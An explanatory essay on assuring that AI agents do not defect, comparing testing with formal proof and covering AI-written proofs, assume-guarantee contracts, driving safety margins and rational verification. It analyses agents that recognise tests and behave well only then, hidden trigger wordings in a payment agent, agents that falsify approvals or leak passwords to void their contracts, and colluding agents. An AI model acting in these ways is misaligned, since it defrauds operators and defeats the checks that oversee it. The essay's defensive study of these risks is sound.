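Tests can fail to resemble deployment through simple oversight. Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, and its cities get no appreciable snow, so the result can't be extended to freeways or snowy roads. A deliberate attacker causes a bigger problem. Suppose the payment program sends money to a stranger whenever an email contains a certain wording, which appears in one ordinary email in a trillion. A test on a million random emails will almost certainly miss it. An attacker who has found the wording can put it in every message, which raises $w_s$ from one in a trillion to nearly one. The risk from such an attacker depends on the largest $d_s$ rather than the average,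 and random tests put no useful bound on the largest.

Testers can respond by searching for the worst inputs themselves. This finds more faults than random testing, but the bound of $3/n$ no longer applies, because chosen inputs are not a random sample. If the search finds no faults, the testers know only that their own methods didn't find any.

The agent may also behave differently under test even when the inputs are perfectly realistic. Developers of current models report that the models sometimes recognise a test as a test. Suppose an agent would defect in a fraction $d$ of real opportunities, but recognises a fraction $r$ of tests and always behaves well in those. The tests then measure $(1-r)d$ instead of $d$, and $n$ clean results give only

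$$d \lesssim \frac{3}{n(1-r)}$$

If the agent recognises nine tests out of ten, ten thousand clean tests provide only as much evidence as a thousand that it doesn't recognise. If it recognises all of them, no number of tests is enough. The testers usually don't know $r$, so they can't simply correct for it.

A related problem is that the failure probability can change over time. Butler and Finelli's calculation assumes that it stays constant, and they note that more testing is needed if it changes, because testers then have to estimate it separately for each stage of a mission. If an agent behaves well only until it controls a large account, its early record is clean because it hasn't yet had the opportunity to defect, and its failure probability rises just when a failure can do more damage.

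The argument for proof is stronger for defection than for ordinary faults, even at the same required failure rate, because the result of a proof doesn't depend on how often a situation comes up or whether the agent takes it for a test. Unlike test results, though, it depends on the model used in the proof.

### What testing does better

A failed test shows that the real system did the wrong thing on a real input, whereas a failed proof attempt may mean only that nobody has found the right invariant. Even a successful proof may concern a model that differs from the machine. Testing exercises the compiler, processor, network and configuration files together, whether or not anybody thought to include them in a model.

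This makes testing a good way to find false assumptions. In kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, random testing of a verified compression program exposed a buffer overflow in the unverified software that the program depended on to run. The same experiment involved 105 million executions and found no memory errors in the application code itself, according to jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026).

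Testing can also deal with requirements that nobody knows how to write down. There is no formal definition of an ambulance, but testers can show a car thousands of real ones. People can also recognise many kinds of bad behaviour that they wouldn't have thought to forbid. The owner of the robot vacuum cleaner that dumps its own dirt would notice within minutes, even though the machine meets its specification.

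### Turning tests into proofs

Until recently, a proof took years of expert labour, as with seL4, so the comparison with testing was often theoretical. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, reports a project that changes this. Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, had the language model Claude write proofs about 123 open-source software libraries.

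The project built on existing tests. Google's OSS-Fuzz service continually tests open-source libraries by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of random or randomly altered inputs and watching for failures. Each library comes with one or more harnesses, short programs that pass the input to the library's functions. Some harnesses also contain assertions, checks that stop the program if something is wrong. A harness for a compression library might compress the input, decompress it, and check that the result matches the original.

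A fuzzer runs the harness on as many inputs as time allows, whereas Claude had to prove that the harness would succeed on every input. The harness already defined correct behaviour, so nobody wrote a separate specification (*Pre-QED*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the property to be proved was that the compiled program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. Claude proved it for 239 harnesses and all inputs under 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has about 160 million digits, so no fuzzer could try more than a tiny fraction of them.

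The proofs are about compiled machine code, so they don't rely on the compiler being correct. They assume a formal model of RISC-V processors and of Linux programs that do one thing at a time. Claude wrote the proofs for Rocq, a proof checker that confirms every step.

#### Bugs found

A proof attempt on faulty code eventually reaches a step that can't succeed, and in some of these cases Claude repaired the code before proving it. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, describes hundreds of bugs found this way that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Electronic invoices are often in XML, so a payment program might well use such a library, and a specially prepared invoice could exploit a flaw in it to take over the program before it makes any decision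 about the invoice.

#### Limits

Each proof covers only the library functions that its harness calls. If the harness contains no assertion about the output, the library could return nonsense without violating the guarantee. *Pre-QED* criticises the approach for these limits and suggests that fuzzing harnesses may be poor environments for verification. People wrote them to provoke crashes, and another program may use the library quite differently. For the payment program, these proofs could rule out attacks that use a malformed file, but not those that use a well-formed file containing malicious instructions for the agent.

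The restriction to RISC-V also matters, because most computers use other processors, and compiling a program for a different processor produces different machine code. *Pre-QED* lists support for more machines and operating systems, and for programs that run several tasks at once, as future work. Part of that work has begun. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux program on x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers. Zellic, a security company, believes it is the first published proof of its kind. Leip notes that x86 is considerably harder to model than RISC-V.

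### What AI-written proofs cost

The proofs in the Anthropic and Theorem project total 180 million lines (Smith 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), and a typical proof is around 600,000 lines (*Pre-QED*). The table compares the project with three others. The figure for CompCert, a verified compiler, comes from Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

| Verified software | Who wrote the proof | Size of the code | Lines of proof | Ratio |
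|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert compiler | people | | | 8 per line |
| seL4 kernel | people | 7,500 lines | 200,000 | 27 per line |
| xv6 kernel | mostly AI agents | 6,657 lines | 1.6 million | 240 per line |
| Typical OSS-Fuzz program | AI | 18,000 instructions | 600,000 | 33 per instruction |

The rows are not strictly comparable. For example, the xv6 proof also covers user-level code on top of the kernel, and an instruction is a smaller unit than a line of C (counted by instructions, the xv6 ratio is about 183). AI-written proofs may also be wordier. Still, the table suggests that AI has made proofs cheaper but not shorter.

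Length matters less than it used to, because people don't have to read the proof. If Rocq accepts it, the theorem follows, however ugly the argument. *Pre-QED* states that the 600,000 lines need essentially no manual review. Producing them still takes computing, which language model developers charge for by the token, a short piece of a word. If a line averages ten tokens, the 180 million lines come to 1.8 billion tokens before counting failed attempts. *Pre-QED* puts reducing this token cost first among its suggested improvements, followed by reusing proofs when several libraries depend on the same code.

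A proof also takes human work on what to prove. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* reports that the researchers in the xv6 project laid out the overall plan in substantial detail and stayed heavily involved in designing the intermediate specifications. Their instructions to the AI agents were about three times as long as the paper. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes a similar experience with cryptography, where most of the human labour went into statements and definitions that people had to review over dozens of rounds. For a full cryptographic protocol, they may have to audit a thousand lines. The company still found this much easier than checking every argument in the original paper by hand.

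Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that the bottleneck has moved to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. They work for a company that sells this kind of expertise, but the other two projects support their conclusion. The OSS-Fuzz project avoided most of the bottleneck by using existing tests as specifications. This is possible only where someone has already written suitable tests, and nobody has written them for a rule such as "never defect".

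### When a proof is worth its price

Whether to pay for a proof on top of testing depends on how much loss it would prevent. Suppose people will use a system $N$ times and each defection costs $C$. Let $p_T$ be the risk of defection per use that testing leaves, and $p_V$ the risk that the proof leaves. The expected loss is $NCp_T$ without the proof and $NCp_V$ with it. A proof that adds a cost of $K$ is therefore worth buying if

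$$N \times C \times (p_T - p_V) > K$$

Suppose an agent will settle 1,000 transactions, and a defection in any of them would cost $1 billion. If the chance of defection per transaction is 1 in 10,000 with testing alone ($p_T$) and 1 in 100,000 with a proof ($p_V$), the proof cuts the expected loss from $100 million to $10 million, so it is worth up to $90 million. seL4's correctness proof took 11 person-years, which would cost $3.3 million at $300,000 a year. If a defection cost only $10,000, the proof would be worth $900, and testing alone would be the sensible choice.

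The formula counts every defection, which assumes the agent can continue after the first. If the first defection ends the operation, the chance of at least one defection, $1-(1-p)^N$, replaces $Np$, and the proof is worth about $85 million. The two estimates are close as long as a defection is unlikely overall.

$K$ includes computing, salaries, and any simplification, lost features or delay that a proof requires. Delay can lead to deaths as well as financial losses. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) considers the possibility that a more permissive standard would help driverless cars improve faster and save more lives overall, but warns that early crashes could cause a backlash that stops the industry.

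#### The risk that testing leaves

In the example, $p_T$ is the upper bound that 30,000 clean tests would give. The true risk could be much lower, which would make the proof worth less. If all rates seemed equally likely before testing, Laplace's rule estimates the rate after $n$ clean trials as $1/(n+2)$, or about 1 in 30,000 here. The table shows how the value of the proof changes.

| $p_T$ | $p_V$ | Most the proof is worth |
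|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0 | $100 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | $90 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | $50 million |
| 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 100,000 | $23 million |
| 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 30,000 | $0 |

The upper bound of $3/n$ holds only if the tests resemble deployment and the agent behaves the same way in both. If the agent recognises nine out of ten tests as tests, the bound rises to 1 in 1,000, and a proof that leaves a risk of 1 in 100,000 is worth up to $990 million. Someone who suspects that an agent could defect deliberately should therefore be willing to pay far more for a proof than the test results alone would justify, provided the proof covers deliberate defection.

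More testing is the obvious alternative to a proof. Another 270,000 clean tests would lower the bound from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. At $100 a test, this would cost $27 million, so if the statistical premises hold, a proof that costs more would be a poor purchase. Testing is not an option for the requirements Butler and Finelli had in mind, because nobody can run the tests they would need.

#### The risk that a proof leaves

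$p_V$ measures the risk of actual defection, so it stays above zero even when there is a proof. The specification may leave something out, the model may be wrong, the hardware may malfunction or the checker may have a bug. $p_V$ is hard to estimate because few verified systems have been in service for long, and each has its own assumptions, so the record of one is weak evidence about another.

In the first two rows of the table, lowering $p_V$ from 1 in 100,000 to zero adds only $10 million. Often we don't need an exact value, only good reason to think that $p_V$ is well below $p_T$, and a careful review of the assumptions can sometimes provide that.

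An average also doesn't show how the risk is distributed. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the specification is complete and the agent will never defect, and a 1% chance that it omits a case and the agent will defect in one use out of 1,000. The average is 1 in 100,000, as in the example. If a thousand firms run the same verified software, they share any omission, and an attacker who discovers it can strike all of them. The formula treats this shared risk the same as a thousand unrelated small ones, although an insurer would treat them differently.

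#### Whose loss counts

The operator who pays for the proof may not bear the whole loss from a defection. If a defection costs $1 billion but only a tenth falls on the operator, the proof is worth at most $9 million to the operator and $90 million to everyone together. If the price is between those figures, the operator will decline a proof that others would want. Regulators can correct this by making the operator liable or by setting a standard. Ashmore argues that estimates of software reliability are important for showing that operators have made risks "as low as reasonably practicable", as a British principle says they should. He warns that where such estimates are possible, operators who merely follow a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk.

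### Testing what a proof takes for granted

Developers rarely have to choose one method for a whole system. They can start with fuzzing, which finds the frequent bugs with little effort, because a proof attempt would keep getting stuck on them. Once those bugs are fixed, a proof can cover the inputs that no fuzzer will reach, and further testing can concentrate on the proof's assumptions.

The Linux kernel accepts small programs from users and must make sure that each is harmless before running it. One approach is to require each program to come with a certificate, a proof of its safety, which a checker inside the kernel examines. *Keel* (2026) presents a checker for these certificates that is itself verified. Its developers still fuzzed it with about 64 million altered certificates in four half-hour campaigns. Fuzzing could reveal whether the compiled C code, running in real memory, behaved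 as the proof assumed, though it could not strengthen the proof itself. Keel never crashed, hung or leaked memory during these tests.

The developers ran an older, unverified checker on the same certificates as Keel, the verified one, and compared the two step by step. If the older checker accepted a step that Keel rejected, either the older checker had a bug or the step was valid but outside Keel's specification, so the developers read each case by hand. This exposed five bugs in the older checker, two of which no other method had found. Judging whether a program's answers are correct is often the most laborious part of testing, and here the verified program served as the standard. Tolmach and Klaus recommend using formal models in a similar way, as references for fuzzing and for checking later versions of the software, even before a proof is complete.

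With 64 million clean results, the $3/n$ bound puts Keel's failure rate below about 1 in 21 million for certificates altered in the same way. An attacker would design a certificate instead of altering one at random, so the proof is better evidence that the checker's logic is correct. But the proof assumes that the compiler and memory work correctly, so the tests are better evidence for those.

Engineers could divide the work on the payment program in a similar way. Suppose a proof shows that no payment leaves without an entry in the approvals file, assuming that only the finance officer can write to that file. Testers then don't need to think of every invoice the program might mishandle. They can instead try to write to the file from every other account, the backup system and the agent itself, and a single success would show that the assumption is false.

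## Guarantees that depend on how other agents behave

The bridge proof assumed that both vehicles obey the rules. Now let B enter without the lock. Starting with both vehicles away and the lock free, four steps lead to a collision:

1. A starts waiting.
2. A finds the lock free, takes it and enters.
3. B starts waiting.
4. B enters anyway.

The proof was sound, but it doesn't apply to a B that crosses without taking the lock. A free lock means the bridge is empty only if B takes the lock every time it crosses. If B enters without it before A arrives, A will find the lock free and drive onto an occupied bridge, even though A followed every rule.

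If a barrier opened only for the lock holder, the proof would not need to assume that B obeys. Without such a barrier, the proof needs some assumption about B, and the possible assumptions vary widely in strength. One assumption is stronger than another if it allows only some of the runs that the other allows. Proofs from weaker assumptions are more useful because they cover more of what B might do.

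Full obedience is the strongest assumption in the bridge example because it fixes all of B's rules. A contract can require much less, perhaps only one property of B's behaviour. A physical limit, such as the strength of B's brakes, excludes only what B couldn't do even if it tried. Assumptions about B's incentives, or about how many agents in a group will misbehave, have no fixed place in this order. Incentives, for example, don't settle whether a vehicle obeys, since it may follow its rules when it would gain by cheating and may malfunction even when it has good reason to behave.

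Assuming nothing about B is also possible, but it can make A useless. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives an example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1. The only unsafe outcome is that both choose 1, and the team scores best when agent 1 chooses 1 and agent 2 chooses 0. If each agent may take only actions that are safe whatever the other does, both have to choose 0. On the bridge, where choosing 1 means entering, neither vehicle would ever cross.

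A commitment from agent 2 always to choose 0 allows agent 1 to choose 1, and the team gets its best score. But agent 1 is now exposed if agent 2 defects:

| | Agent 2 chooses 0 | Agent 2 chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 relies on nobody and chooses 0 | safe | safe |
| Agent 1 relies on the commitment and chooses 1 | safe, with the best score | unsafe |

The benefit of cooperation and the harm from defection both come from agent 1's reliance on the commitment.

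### Contracts

A contract pairs an assumption about the environment with a guarantee that holds if the assumption does. Verification researchers write the corresponding claim about a component $M$ as a triple, $\langle A\rangle\, M\, \langle P\rangle$. It means that whenever $M$ is part of a system that satisfies the assumption $A$, the system also satisfies the property $P$. Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2003), in *Learning Assumptions for Compositional Verification*, give the simplest rule for combining proofs about two components:

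$$\frac{\langle A\rangle\, M_1\, \langle P\rangle \qquad \langle \text{true}\rangle\, M_2\, \langle A\rangle}{\langle \text{true}\rangle\, M_1 \parallel M_2\, \langle P\rangle}$$

Here "true" means that no assumption is necessary, and $M_1 \parallel M_2$ is the two components running together. On the bridge, $M_1$ could be vehicle A with the lock, and $M_2$ could be vehicle B. Vehicle A's manufacturer proves that the vehicles never collide as long as vehicle B satisfies the assumption $A$, and vehicle B's manufacturer proves that B satisfies it. Neither manufacturer has to see the other's software or search all the combinations of the two vehicles' internal states, which cause state explosion.

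A good $A$ is hard to find because it has to be strong enough for the first proof and weak enough for the second. Cobleigh and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm that starts from a rough guess. If the first proof fails, the algorithm strengthens the assumption. If the second fails, it checks whether the failure could really cause a violation, and weakens the assumption if not. The algorithm always terminates, either with a proof or with a real violation. They applied it to software for K9, an experimental Mars rover at NASA.

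If this search runs to its limit, it finds the weakest assumption, which allows exactly the environments in which the component works. For vehicle A, the weakest assumption about B has two parts: B doesn't enter while A is crossing, and the lock isn't free while B is crossing. B can break any other rule, for example by jumping the queue or keeping the lock all day, which would delay A but can't cause a collision.

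*Learning-based Formal Synthesis of Cooperative Multi-agent Systems* (Dai, Benini and colleagues, 2017) applies the same idea to larger groups, using a rule for $n$ components, and demonstrates the method with three robots. Each component must satisfy the shared property under its own assumption, and no run that breaks the property may violate all the assumptions at once. Any run that broke the property would therefore satisfy at least one assumption, and the component with that assumption would have prevented it.

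#### When each side relies on the other

B's manufacturer may also want to assume something about A. Each vehicle is then guaranteed to behave correctly if the other does, which looks circular. Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, showed when this circular reasoning is valid. In one of their examples, two programs each control one number, which starts at 0. Each program repeatedly copies the other's number into its own.

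Suppose each program's contract requires it to keep its number at 0, provided the other program does the same. Both programs satisfy their contracts, and together they keep both numbers at 0. If either number ever changed, one program would have to be the first to change its number. The other program would have kept its number at 0 until then, so the first program would have violated its contract.

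If each contract instead requires the program's number to eventually become 1, provided the other's does, the same two programs still satisfy their contracts. But both numbers stay at 0 forever, because each program waits for the other. There is no first violation, because at every moment either number could still become 1 later.

The difference is the one between safety and liveness. Even for safety, however, the contract needs careful wording. The obvious form is "if $E$, then $M$", where $E$ is the assumption and $M$ the guarantee. Abadi and Lamport had used this form in earlier work, and it has a loophole: the system can break its guarantee first, and the contract is still satisfied if the environment breaks the assumption later. Their replacement requires the guarantee to last at least one step longer than the assumption:

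$$\text{for every } i \ge 0: \quad E \text{ holds for the first } i \text{ steps} \;\Rightarrow\; M \text{ holds for the first } i+1 \text{ steps}$$

The extra step also determines who is at fault if both sides break their promises at the same moment. If this happens at step 10, each side's assumption held for the first nine steps, so each was still bound to keep its promise at step 10, and both have violated their contracts.

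Adalat and colleagues use a related idea for agents that learn. They check all the agents' commitments together before each agent gets a list of permitted actions. An agent can keep learning within its list without endangering the others, because the check covered every combination of actions the lists allow.

Contracts about liveness need a different repair. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Contract-Based Distributed Synthesis in Two-Objective Parity Games*, describe a pen factory with two robots that both collect material from the same cell. If one robot parks there for good, the other can never do its job. Write $A_i$ for what robot $i$ assumes, $G_i$ for what it guarantees to the other, and $\Phi_i$ for its own task. Each robot has to satisfy

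$$G_i \wedge (A_i \Rightarrow \Phi_i)$$

Each robot $i$ now guarantees unconditionally that it will keep leaving the cell ($G_i$). Only its own task depends on the other robot's behaviour. Each guarantee implies the other robot's assumption, so both assumptions hold and both robots complete their tasks.

This solution suits a factory whose owner designed both robots. It would suit rivals less well, because a robot with an unconditional obligation has to keep leaving the cell even if the other robot has stopped doing so. Unlike a player in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, it can't punish the other by withholding cooperation.

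#### Contracts for language-model agents

Researchers have begun to write contracts for agents built on language models. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that issues refunds. The contract guarantees that the agent refunds no more than the authorised limit, assuming that a policy service supplies valid authorisation information. If an attacker corrupts the policy service so that it wrongly authorises a million-dollar refund, the agent can pay it without violating the contract.

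Someone also has to prove that the agent fulfills its part of the contract. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes adapting contracts to language models as an open challenge, since a model's outputs can vary for the same input. The survey found no general framework for combining proofs about arbitrary groups of agents. According to the survey, some failures, such as collusion, don't reduce to properties of individual agents. A contract can cover collusion only if its author has thought about what the agents might do together.

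### Meeting a contract by breaking its assumption

A contract of the form "if the assumption holds, then the guarantee holds" has another loophole. A system satisfies the contract whenever the assumption is false, even if the system itself made it false.

A system can satisfy a guarantee that depends on an assumption by making the assumption false. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a coach who promises to win a match provided none of the players gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning, or by injuring a player in the last few minutes. In the paper's logical version, the environment is assumed to send requests forever, but never to repeat one before the system has granted it. The system must grant each request in the next step. If the system never grants anything, the environment has to stop after its first request.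 It then fails to send requests forever, so the assumption is false and the system has met its specification.

This happens in practice with reactive synthesis, in which a tool constructs a strategy that satisfies a given specification. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes a test of an existing tool, slugs, on two robots in a six-cell maze. Each robot had to keep visiting two corners, and both had to use the same middle passage. Slugs designed a strategy for one robot on the assumption that the other would keep visiting its own corners.

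In the strategy that slugs produced, the first robot waits for the other robot to leave its starting corner, then moves into that corner and stays there forever. If the other robot doesn't set off immediately, the first one parks in the middle passage instead. Either way, the other robot can no longer visit both its corners. This makes the assumption false, so the first robot satisfies its specification without doing its job.

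#### Remedies

Majumdar and colleagues also require that, at every point in every run, the environment can still fulfil its liveness assumptions. They call this property non-conflictingness. Parking in the passage violates it immediately. Their algorithm finds a strategy in which the robots take turns and both do their jobs. Its worst-case running time grows with the square of the number of states, as it does for the standard algorithm, so getting the better behaviour takes little extra computation.

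Another remedy is to restrict which assumptions are allowed. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) requires that the environment be able to satisfy an assumption whatever the system does. *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis* (2023) adds that an assumption should be permissive, meaning it shouldn't rule out ways of cooperating that would have worked. This matters when engineers have to agree on the assumptions before they have built all the components.

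Bloem and colleagues trace the problem to how the standard method ranks outcomes, and they compare that ranking with one that rewards cooperation. Only the order of the numbers assigned to the outcomes matters, not their exact values.

| Outcome | Standard ranking | Cooperative ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption and guarantee both hold | 1 | 1 |
| Only the guarantee holds | 1 | 0.75 |
| Only the assumption holds | 0 | 0.25 |
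| Neither holds | 1 | 0 |

When neither side does what it should, the standard method still counts the system as fully correct, while the cooperative ranking puts this outcome last. The standard method also lets a system do less than it could once an assumption fails. Suppose an air traffic system has a guarantee for up to 100 planes, and a 101st arrives. The assumption has failed, so the system could stop serving every plane and still be correct. Bloem and colleagues want it to keep serving the planes as well as it can. They reviewed many proposed remedies and argued that each falls short in at least one respect.

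The payment program shows how much can depend on the choice of remedy. Its guarantee applies only if nobody but the finance officer writes to the approvals file. If the program itself writes a false approval into the file, the guarantee no longer applies, and the program can pay anyone. The 2008 condition catches this because nobody in the environment can stop the program from writing to the file.

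But suppose the program emails the officer's password to a supplier. The supplier could still choose not to use it, so the environment can satisfy the assumption, and the specification passes both the 2008 test and the test for non-conflictingness. The company needs a separate, unconditional guarantee that the program never writes to the file or reveals the password. In general, when an agent can influence the assumption that limits it, the safest course is to prove that the agent never uses that influence.

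### Physical limits

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) concede that no car can guarantee to avoid every accident, because a car with others on all sides can't stop one of them from swerving into it. They therefore aim for a car that never *causes* an accident, and call their definition of this Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

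For a car that follows another, RSS requires a minimum gap. Let $v_r$ and $v_f$ be the speeds of the rear and front cars and $\rho$ the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car may accelerate at up to $a$, and afterwards it brakes at a rate of at least $b_r$. The front car brakes at no more than $b_f$. The gap is

$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right)$$

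The formula describes the worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car speeds up for the whole response time before it starts to brake. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before braking, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with $\rho = 0.5$ s, $a = 3$ m/s², $b_r = 4$ m/s² and $b_f = 8$ m/s². The rear car covers about 15.4 metres before braking and 124 metres while braking. The front car needs 56.25 metres to stop, so the gap has to be about 83 metres.

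If the front car can brake at 12 m/s² instead, it stops within 37.5 metres, so the gap has to be about 102 metres. A rear car that kept only 83 metres would hit it at about 12 m/s, or 44 km/h. The proof that 83 metres is enough is still correct, but it depends on the assumption that the front car has weaker brakes.

A long enough gap removes the need for any assumption about the front car's brakes. If the front car could stop instantly, perhaps by hitting a wall, the last term of the formula would be zero. Weaker assumptions use up more road, as a calculation for a lane of cars five metres long shows:

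| Hardest braking by the front car | Gap | Cars per hour in one lane |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 83 m | about 1,220 |
| 12 m/s² | 102 m | about 1,010 |
| Stops instantly | 139 m | about 750 |

A vehicle that assumes nothing about the other vehicle can never cross the bridge. A car on this road can still drive without assuming anything about how hard the car ahead can brake, but the lane then carries almost 40% fewer cars than it does with the 8 m/s² assumption.

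#### The proof

*Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) proves that cars that keep this gap don't collide. The proof was done in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. In the model, the front car can have any acceleration within its limits, at any time. The proof therefore covers a driver who brakes to cause a crash as well as one who brakes for a child.

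The key to the proof is an invariant. If $x_r$ and $x_f$ are the positions of the two cars, then

$$x_r \le x_f \quad \text{and} \quad x_r + \frac{v_r^2}{2b_r} \;\le\; x_f + \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

The invariant is that the rear car is behind the front car and would stop behind it if both braked now. As with the bridge, "no collision" is too weak to be an invariant on its own, because it still holds a moment before an unavoidable crash.

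The proof also requires $b_r < b_f$, without which the formula can give an unsafe following distance. Suppose a sports car that brakes at 10 m/s² is behind a loaded lorry that brakes at 4 m/s². Ignoring response time, the car needs 45 metres to stop from 30 m/s, and the lorry needs 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s. The formula gives a safe distance of zero, so it would allow the car to be touching the lorry's bumper while travelling 10 m/s faster. *Towards a Complete Safety Framework for Longitudinal Driving* identifies this flaw in RSS and proposes a framework that covers such cases.

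#### Where the limits come from

The value $b_f = 8$ is somebody's choice rather than a fact about cars. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who worked for Mobileye, a company that develops self-driving technology, say the parameters need to be settled in discussion with regulators. A regulator who chooses 8 when some cars can brake at 12 accepts some crashes so that the road can carry more traffic.

The right values also change with the weather and the road. *VLM-CASE* (2026) cites research showing that braking and friction vary so much that parameters fixed at design time are either unsafe or too cautious. If a wet patch reduces the rear car's braking from 4 to 3 m/s² while the front car is still on dry road, the required gap in the example grows from 83 metres to almost 125.

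Physical limits alone can't guarantee safety when two cars drive towards each other in the same lane. According to Strauss and Mitsch, RSS makes both responsible for avoiding a collision, and its formula for this case adds the distances that the two cars need to stop. With the numbers above, that comes to about 279 metres. The earlier guarantee allowed for anything the front car's brakes could do, but this one depends on the oncoming driver following the rule and braking. If that driver keeps accelerating and there is nowhere to turn off, no gap is long enough.

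RSS also distinguishes between causing an accident and being in one. This distinction makes sense for traffic law, because a company can reasonably refuse to pay for a crash that someone else caused. It is less reassuring when a single defection would be ruinous, because the victim suffers the same loss whoever is to blame.

### Incentives

Contracts work best among agents that want the same result. *Contract-based Design and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems with Quantitative Temporal Requirements* (Dewes and Dimitrova, 2025) assumes that agents cooperate. In its example, two lorries supply a construction site, and a third vehicle films it. When the site calls for a delivery in bad weather, one lorry has to go. Going halves that lorry's own score but lowers the team's total by only a twelfth, whereas ignoring the call lowers the total by half. A contract can settle which lorry goes. If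 each lorry cared only about its own score, both would prefer to stay at home, and a proof that assumed they would honour the contract would guarantee little.

Rational verification checks a property only in runs where the other agents act in line with their own goals, rather than in every run the model allows. Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin (2024) argue in *As Soon as Possible but Rationally* that this is often more practical when the other agents are humans or sophisticated robots, because we may know their goals even if we can't model how they work.

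In their set-up, the system announces its strategy $\sigma_0$ and sticks to it. The other agents then respond. The most common definition of a rational response is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can lower its own cost by changing its strategy while everyone else's stays the same. If $\sigma$ is the whole set of strategies, this means that for every other agent $i$ and every alternative strategy $\tau_i$,

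$$\text{cost}_i(\sigma) \;\le\; \text{cost}_i(\tau_i, \sigma_{-i})$$

where $\sigma_{-i}$ stands for everyone else's strategies. The system passes if the property holds in every equilibrium that contains $\sigma_0$.

If the disobedient vehicle, B, incurs a penalty of 100 for entering an occupied bridge and none for waiting, it can still choose to enter, so ordinary verification finds the collision. But entering is never part of an equilibrium, because B could avoid the penalty by waiting. The bridge therefore passes rational verification without a barrier or any promise from B.

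Now somebody offers B 150 to enter while A is crossing. B would net 50 by entering, so it enters. The bridge, the lock and the vehicles have not changed. The earlier proof is still valid for the costs in its model, but the model left out the payment.

The result could at least include its limit, which is that B waits as long as nobody offers it more than 100. That may be good enough for a farm track, but it's a weak assurance if A is carrying a million in cash. The limit also depends on who pays for the crash. If an insurer covers 90% of B's loss, entering costs B only 10, and a bribe of 11 is enough. As in the first section, a larger loss to A does not deter B.

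#### Agents that act together

A Nash equilibrium is defined by whether any agent could gain by changing its strategy alone, so it describes collusion poorly. Suppose two agents can defraud a third party, and each can either stay loyal to its partner or report the fraud. Their payoffs are those of the Prisoner's Dilemma in the first section, with loyalty as cooperation and reporting as defection. The only equilibrium is for both to report. By rational verification, the fraud would always come to light, but it stays hidden if the partners manage to trust each other. Agents that can read each other's code might find it easier to trust each other than people do.

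Bruyère and colleagues also study a definition of rationality for agents that collaborate. It includes only Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning that no other outcome is better for one agent without being worse for another. Mutual loyalty qualifies, so verification under this definition detects the fraud. But the definition excludes the outcome in which both report, because both agents would be better off if both stayed loyal. Each definition leaves out runs that the other includes, so someone who doesn't know whether the agents will collude should check both.

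Even when the agents' goals are known, the check can be slow. For agents that want to reach certain states as efficiently as possible, Bruyère and colleagues prove that the Nash version is coNP-complete. A bad equilibrium has a compact description, but every known method for showing that none exists takes exponential time in the worst case. The Pareto version is harder still if, as most researchers believe, two particular complexity classes are different.

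The larger problem is knowing the agents' goals. Rational verification addresses defection caused by incentives, provided the model includes all of them. An agent with learned goals may have some that its developers never specified. If an attacker takes over an agent, it will act on the attacker's goals. In both cases, the proof would apply to an agent whose goals differ from those of the real one.

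### Numbers

A group of agents can sometimes tolerate a few defectors without knowing who they are. The guarantee then depends on at most $f$ of the $n$ agents being Byzantine, meaning they may have any goals and behave arbitrarily, including by lying and colluding. The rest have to follow the rules.

Suppose a controller tells vehicles B and C, at opposite ends of the bridge, whose turn it is. To guard against a dishonest controller, B and C also tell each other what they heard. They have to agree on whose turn it is, and if the controller is honest, an honest vehicle has to follow its instruction. One of the three participants may be Byzantine. No set of rules can make this work, as two cases show:

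- **C lies.** The controller tells both vehicles that it's B's turn. C falsely tells B that the controller said "C's turn". B has to go, because the controller is honest.
- **The controller lies.** It tells B that it's B's turn and tells C that it's C's turn. C truthfully passes on what it heard.

B receives the same messages in both cases, so it must act the same way in both and go. When the controller lies, C is in the equivalent position. For all C knows, the controller is honest and B is lying, so C goes too and they meet in the middle. Extra rounds of messages don't help, because the liar can keep up the pretence.

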